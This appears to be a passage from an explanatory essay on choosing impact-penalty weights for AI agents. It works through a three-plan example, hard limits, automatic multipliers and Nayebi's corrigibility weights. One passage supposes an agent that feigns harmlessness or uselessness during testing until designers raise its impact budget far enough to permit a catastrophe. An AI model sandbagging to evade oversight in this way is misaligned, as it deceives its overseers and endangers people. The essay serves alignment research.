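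The ratio can also approach 1 when everything has a large impact. Lindner and colleagues note that in chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances grow, any action leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced. If the measure scores a change in the weather the same as a hurricane, any λ either stops the agent from acting or permits the hurricane. They expect the problem to be worse for agents that predict consequences in detail. Armstrong and Levinstein worry instead that people's reactions to the mere fact that a powerful AI had acted might affect AI development and economic policy, so there might be no safe range for the weight.

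In the three-plan example, the range disappears when the useful plan's impact rises from 1 to 6. The useful plan then overtakes doing nothing at 6/0.6 = 10, the same point at which the catastrophe does. If the useful plan's impact is above 6, the agent never chooses it, even though the catastrophe still has a greater impact.

### Will the designers stop?

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner reports another objection, from the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, that greedy operators are bound to abuse the scheme by relaxing λ too far. An agent that does useful work at ρ = 2 might do slightly better work at 3 and cause no visible problems at 4, 8 or 16. In the example, the designers would see the same useful plan at every setting up to 22.5 and could not tell how close they were to the catastrophe.

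Turner accepted the criticism. He saw no way to find the lowest workable and safe setting automatically without building in human values. He preferred a parameter that designers can raise step by step to a design with an unknown tolerance for impact. He advised stopping as soon as the system is useful, because nobody knows which new plans a higher setting allows until they try it. The buffer theorem makes this advice somewhat more concrete, since designers have to say in advance what utility counts as satisfactory. They could write that figure down before the first run, though nothing forces them to keep to it.

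Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about penalty weights throughout deep learning. When a safety requirement exists only as a weight, lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning. If the requirement were a stated limit, anyone could see it being relaxed and object.

An agent with a large budget might pretend to be harmless while people test it. Turner replies that designers who start with a small budget and raise it slowly would test the agent before it has a large one. He expects that the agent won't cooperate with versions of itself that have larger budgets and will instead do its best with the budget it has.

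This may fail if the agent's plans extend past the next change in ρ. Suppose ρ is 2 and the agent expects the designers to keep raising it until they see useful work. The useful plan is worth 0.1 now. If the agent judges later impact at the current ρ, causing the catastrophe later is worth 1 − 10/2 = −4, so it carries out the useful plan. If it judges later impact at the ρ that will apply then, causing the catastrophe at ρ = 25 is worth 1 − 10/25 = 0.6, so it has a reason to appear useless until ρ reaches 25.

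Lindner and colleagues suggest instead treating a high penalty as a signal that the agent should ask its designers for feedback. This would allow more useful work without changing λ. Approving one plan permits only that plan, while raising ρ from 2 to 25 in the example permits every plan that wins at the new rate. But the designers need to understand what they are approving and answer often enough for the agent to be useful.

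### Hard limits

Designers could also drop the exchange rate, set a limit on impact, and have the agent choose the highest-utility plan within it. In the example, the agent picks the useful plan if the limit is at least 1 but below 10, and the catastrophe if it is 10 or more. The catastrophe's threshold is ten times the useful plan's, compared with 13.5 times under the exchange rate. Turner prefers the exchange rate partly because it tends to leave a wider gap between the two thresholds.

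The exchange rate also discourages the agent from accepting much more impact for a small gain in utility. Suppose a fourth plan has a utility of 0.61 and an impact of 9. With a limit of 9, the agent accepts nine times the impact of the useful plan for an extra 0.01 of utility. Under the exchange rate, it wouldn't prefer this plan to the useful one until ρ reached 8/0.01 = 800, far above the value at which it starts to prefer the catastrophic plan. One commenter favoured a limit because an AI might find a plan with enormous impact and even greater utility. Turner replied that utility can't exceed 1.

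On the other hand, a limit can let the agent choose plans that it wouldn't choose under any exchange rate. If the useful plan has an impact of 7, the agent never chooses it under any exchange rate, but it does under any limit from 7 up to 10. Ramirez and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same problem, which is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit. If the designers replace the limit with a penalty of c · sin x, no value of c gives the right answer, which lies between the two endpoints. Any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which ignores the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit as strictly as possible but does worst on the task.

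A limit on impact, unlike λ, doesn't depend on the size of the primary reward, because multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change which plan within the limit is best. The limit must still be expressed in some unit of impact, so it needs a stable divisor as much as λ does.

*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, calls it an open problem to use an impact penalty as a satisfactory constraint. It suggests that an agent should at least avoid actions off the efficient frontier, meaning actions for which some alternative offers more value at the same impact. This rules out pointless damage, but it can't replace a limit on impact, because the catastrophe in the example is the only plan that offers a utility of 1 and is therefore on the frontier.

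### Automatic multipliers

Choosing a limit doesn't make an agent respect it during training. One common method sets up a *constrained decision process*, in which the agent maximizes its reward while keeping its expected total penalty within a limit, and adjusts λ by the same rule as Overman and Bayati, with measured impact in place of observed harm:

new λ = old λ + η · (impact − limit)

As before, η is the step size, and here λ never goes below zero. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ then acts as a Lagrange multiplier, the value at which the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one. The designers choose a limit they can interpret, and training finds this value.

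Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that adjust the penalty during training when a requirement isn't negotiable. In one example, at least half of a neural network's weights must be zero. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven training runs, two to bracket the target and five to narrow it down, while the adjusting method needed one. Needing fewer runs matters even more for an impact penalty, because bracketing the target means running the agent with a penalty too low to be safe.

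But the automatic method can also err on the unsafe side. Suppose the agent has the same three plans, with η = 0.01, a limit of 2 and a cautious starting λ of 1. While the agent idles, its impact is 2 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.02 each time. Once λ is below 0.6, the agent carries out the useful plan. That plan's impact of 1 is also below the limit, so λ keeps falling, now by 0.01 each time. After about fifty useful plans, λ reaches 0.04 and the agent causes the catastrophe. That raises λ by 0.08, to 0.12, and the agent carries out eight more useful plans before the next catastrophe. The average impact over each cycle of nine plans is (10 + 8 × 1)/9 = 2, exactly the limit.

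The rule behaves like Demski's greedy operator, since it relaxes whenever any allowance is unused. It would stop at the useful plan only if the limit were exactly 1, and to set that limit the designers would need to know the plan's impact in advance. Ramirez and colleagues get the right answer in their cosine example by damping the updates, but the solution there can take any value in a range, whereas here there is no plan between the useful one and the catastrophe. Overman and Bayati's method likewise controls only an average, which is a reasonable target for rude replies or failed tests but not for damage that happens only once.

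### Strict priorities

Aran Nayebi avoids the exchange between safety and reward in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* by ranking the agent's aims. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, the task. The agent still maximizes a weighted sum, but the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a safety term. Writing w₄ for the weight on impact and w₅ for the weight on the task, the proof requires

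w₄ > (2B/c) · w₅

where B is the largest size the task reward can have, and c, a number between 0 and 1, serves as the smallest impact penalty that has to outweigh the task.

The ratio w₄/w₅ plays the role of λ. With B = 1, it must exceed 20 when c = 0.1 and 2,000 when c = 0.001. The designers therefore calculate λ instead of tuning it, but they still need a bound on the reward and a unit for specifying which impacts are too small to matter.

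Such weights are far stricter than any the relaxation procedure would produce. In the three-plan example, the agent does useful work only when λ is below 0.6, so at λ = 20 it does nothing. Nayebi's agent instead proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it, but the single-round theorem still has it minimize impact before it considers the task. To get the useful plan, the designers would have to count that plan's impact as zero, which brings back a hard limit.

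Nayebi extends the guarantee to longer interactions, where the discount factor γ matters. Each safety margin, the amount by which a safety term outweighs the terms below it, must then exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, with w₅ multiplied by B. The margin for impact is c · w₄ − 2B · w₅, which is less than w₄. Since w₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, the margin is less than a quarter of the sum. The condition can therefore hold only if 2γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/4, so γ must be below 1/9. At γ = 1/9, a reward two steps away counts for about 1% of its value.

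Nayebi describes the weights as fixed and lists automatic adjustment as future work, including widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1. Wider gaps wouldn't meet this condition, because the sum of the weights grows along with the margins.
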